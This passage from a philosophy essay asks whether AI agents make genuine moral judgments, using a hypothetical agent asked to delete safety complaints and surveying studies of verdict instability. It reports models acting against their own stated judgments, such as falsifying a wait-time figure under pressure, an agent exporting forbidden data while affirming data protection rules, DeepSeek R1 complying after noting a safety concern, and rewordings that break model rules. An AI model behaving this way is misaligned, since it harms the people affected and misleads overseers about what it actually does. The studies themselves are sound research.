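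A planning expressivist needs evidence that the agent has rejected deletion and hasn't merely settled on something else. The agent's plan should also cover other people's situations, so the agent should hold that the manager of another building ought not to delete such complaints either. Disagreement must also be possible. Suppose Irene persuades the agent that the law requires it to erase the complaints. If it made a judgment before, it should now treat that judgment as mistaken or explain why the new information makes a difference. If it writes "I ought to do this" and doesn't try to reconcile this with its first answer when shown both, the first answer was more like Vera's habit of salting her soup than a plan. On the original facts alone, a planning expressivist should suspend judgment.

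### Whether moral verdicts survive a new wording

Several of these tests require the agent to treat a case the same way when its description changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They had one model rewrite each dilemma in eleven ways, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. They collected 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

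Small edits, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance, since 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed when the models received the same text again. But retelling the story in the first or third person, without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3 percent. Two people checked a sample of 100 rewritten dilemmas and agreed that the moral conflict was unchanged in all of them.

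The way van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict affected the verdict even more. When they varied the instructions, for example by asking for an explanation first or by giving no instructions, the models reached the same verdict under all three arrangements in only 35.7 percent of cases. Some of that disagreement may come from sorting free-form answers into five categories, because human annotators doing the same sorting agreed only 66 percent of the time.

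A planning expressivist should find the retellings especially troubling, because a plan for what to do in the narrator's position shouldn't depend on who tells the story. However, many of the unstable verdicts concerned ambiguous cases. People waver on those too, though few are unsure whether a manager should hide complaints from a safety inspector.

Newer models have similar trouble with a simpler change, reversing the order of the options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs, such as acts of disloyalty or unfairness, and asked which was worse. They tested whether each model's choices formed a ranking. If a model considers A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, it can't be choosing by how bad it takes each wrong to be. Each model judged six sets of descriptions in both orders.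 In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed which choices failed to fit one. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same results in three of its six sets.

When Wasson and colleagues combined all of a model's choices, four of the five models seemed to have a sensible ranking, much like most people's, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this hid the fact that the combined ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. However, the researchers read each choice from the first token of the answer, before the model could do any reasoning, so the experiment measured something closer to snap judgments.

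Both experiments compared separate conversations. If each conversation has its own planner, a changed verdict is more like two people disagreeing than one person changing her mind. On this view, each planner can still be consistent, but whether Irene gets one that objects may depend on how she happens to phrase her request.

### Whether agents do what they say is right

Irene should also check that the files are still there. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes an agent that said it had to follow data protection rules while querying and exporting the forbidden data. If her agent had written "I ought not to do this" while deleting the complaints, a dispositionalist would have little reason to credit it with the judgment. An expressivist might at first think of Milgram's volunteers, who gave the shocks while accepting a norm against doing so.

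To measure how often models act against their own judgment, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, wrote 248 scenarios with the help of two other models. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency room wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model was asked what Dana should do and, in a separate conversation, to play Dana and choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

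Reblitz-Richardson then looked at the scenarios in which the model's judgment was stable and its actions either varied or clearly contradicted that judgment. In 19 percent of them, the model usually did what it had judged to be wrong. The figure was 10 percent without a bonus or other pressure, and 58 percent when the model had orders to do the wrong thing. The difference between 19 and 10 percent is barely distinguishable from chance, but a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities for each option showed a small but clear effect of pressure.

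Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap between judgment and action. The test detected no gap in three other small models. The models could reason before they judged but had to act immediately. The two that showed the gap chose the wrong action less often when they first reasoned about what was at stake. This is some evidence of a state that can guide action but sometimes fails to, as in weakness of will. However, Rakshit and Zhang (2026) found in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* that models often wrote dialogue that did not match the values they expressed, even when they reasoned explicitly.

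Another of Reblitz-Richardson's results helps with the problem of the clerk and the handbook. In some further scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward following the rule. The "ought" that guided them seems to have been close to "the rule requires it". A person can sincerely judge that she ought to follow a rule even when it does harm, but someone who never considers breaking it may only be reporting what the rule requires.

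There is less evidence about stronger models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to send a small sum in bitcoin to various recipients, counted how often each model tried, and had the models rate how much they liked each donation. The correlation between these ratings and how often the models tried was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models' stated preferences therefore help predict what they do, though liking a donation is not the same as thinking that one ought to make it.

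People also fall short of their stated values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values they endorsed only weakly matched the ones their decisions reflected. So unless people make no normative judgments either, such a gap isn't enough to show that a system makes none.

### Shallow dispositions and deliberation

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that current training gives language models shallow dispositions instead of a capacity for normative deliberation. Developers reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. In Irene's request, helpfulness conflicts with honesty and harmlessness. According to Millière, an ordinary model has no way to work out which norm matters more in her case. It follows whichever disposition her wording activates most strongly,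 so a different wording can lead it to delete the complaints. He thinks this explains why people keep finding prompts that make models break their own rules. Developers can train a model to resist each prompt they discover, but the training doesn't carry over well to new ones.

People fall for similar tricks. A caller who claims to be a colleague in trouble may talk an employee into revealing a password. But Millière says that people can stop and ask what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help. For a system to deliberate in this sense, it must at least:

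- notice when norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations;
- assess how relevant and how strong each norm is in the circumstances;
- resolve the conflict by weighing them;
- act on the result.

Reasoning in writing before answering may not be enough for a model to meet these conditions. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied with the harmful request anyway. He is more hopeful about OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains models to reason about written safety policies. But given Reblitz-Richardson's result, that training might produce a model that reliably identifies what the policies require without making normative judgments of its own.

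A dispositionalist can object that deliberating is itself something a system is disposed to do. Millière can accept this, because his complaint is that the models' dispositions respond to the wrong things, such as phrasing, and he could put that in a dispositionalist's terms. A stronger objection is that failing under attack doesn't show that a system never deliberates. An employee who gives a password to a clever impostor may still have thought carefully last week about whether to report her boss.

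His examples are also from early 2025. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says that the best current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But Lazar, with Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, also criticizes research on models' moral competence for relying too much on prepackaged scenarios. Nobody told Irene's agent that it was facing a moral problem, so it had to see for itself that the inspection mattered.

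Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. A model may have seen every standard dilemma, and the commentary on it, in its training data. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, they propose that researchers invent new cases and then vary both details that matter and details that don't. For example, Irene's agent should respond differently if the complaints are duplicates, but not if she asks on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

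*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) suggests challenging each step of a model's moral argument, on the assumption that an imitation will break down under questioning. A good enough imitation might hold up, since even Block's machine would have a sensible answer to every challenge. If a real system passed, researchers would still need to find out whether it works by weighing moral considerations or by predicting what people would like to hear.

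### Arguing with the agent, relying on it and retraining it

If the agent has made a judgment, Irene can disagree with it. If it only has a tendency to refuse, she can find that useful or annoying, or report a fault. Either way, she can start by giving it a reason, such as that the inspector already has copies of all the complaints and the tenants have asked her to erase their personal details. If the agent then deletes the files and changes its view of similar cases, arguing with it worked, whatever theory of judgment is true. Even if the agent judges nothing, its sentence may lead Irene and her business partner to disagree about what to do with the complaints.

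Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a model's outputs don't assert anything, they aren't testimony. Irene could still learn from them, as she could learn from a smoke alarm that there is a fire. But to rely on the agent this way, she needs to know how often it objects when something really is wrong, and she can't find that out without making some moral judgments herself. She should also remember that the agent has heard only her side. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, models blamed the narrator more often after a line was added saying that other people did. It is safest for her to ask the agent for its reasons. If it says that the tenants could get carbon monoxide poisoning, that claim is worth checking even if the agent's output isn't testimony.

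Suppose the developers retrain the agent because it refuses too many harmless requests, and afterward it deletes the complaints. The training may have changed its judgment or only its conduct, and Reblitz-Richardson's method gives the developers a way to tell which. If the agent still says that another manager's assistant ought not to delete such complaints, the training probably changed only what it does. If it now approves of deleting them in every version of the case, its judgment has changed too, assuming it had one. The developers therefore shouldn't be satisfied just because a model's actions match its judgments, since the actions of a model that cheats and thinks cheating is right would match them too.

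Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 began with identical parameters, but Meta's training produced a model with a gap between judgment and action, while the training for Tulu 3 produced one without a detectable gap. Developers can try to close such gaps without deciding whether the models' answers are really judgments. Millière likewise defines the alignment problem in terms of behavior, so that he doesn't have to say what it would take for a system to have values.

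Much of what Irene needs to do doesn't depend on the metaphysics either. She is responsible for having asked, whatever the agent thought of her request. Her company should check the log of what the agent did instead of trusting what it wrote, and should test it with several wordings before relying on it to refuse. It can also keep backups and require a second person to approve any deletion, which would protect the complaints whether the agent judges badly or doesn't judge at all.
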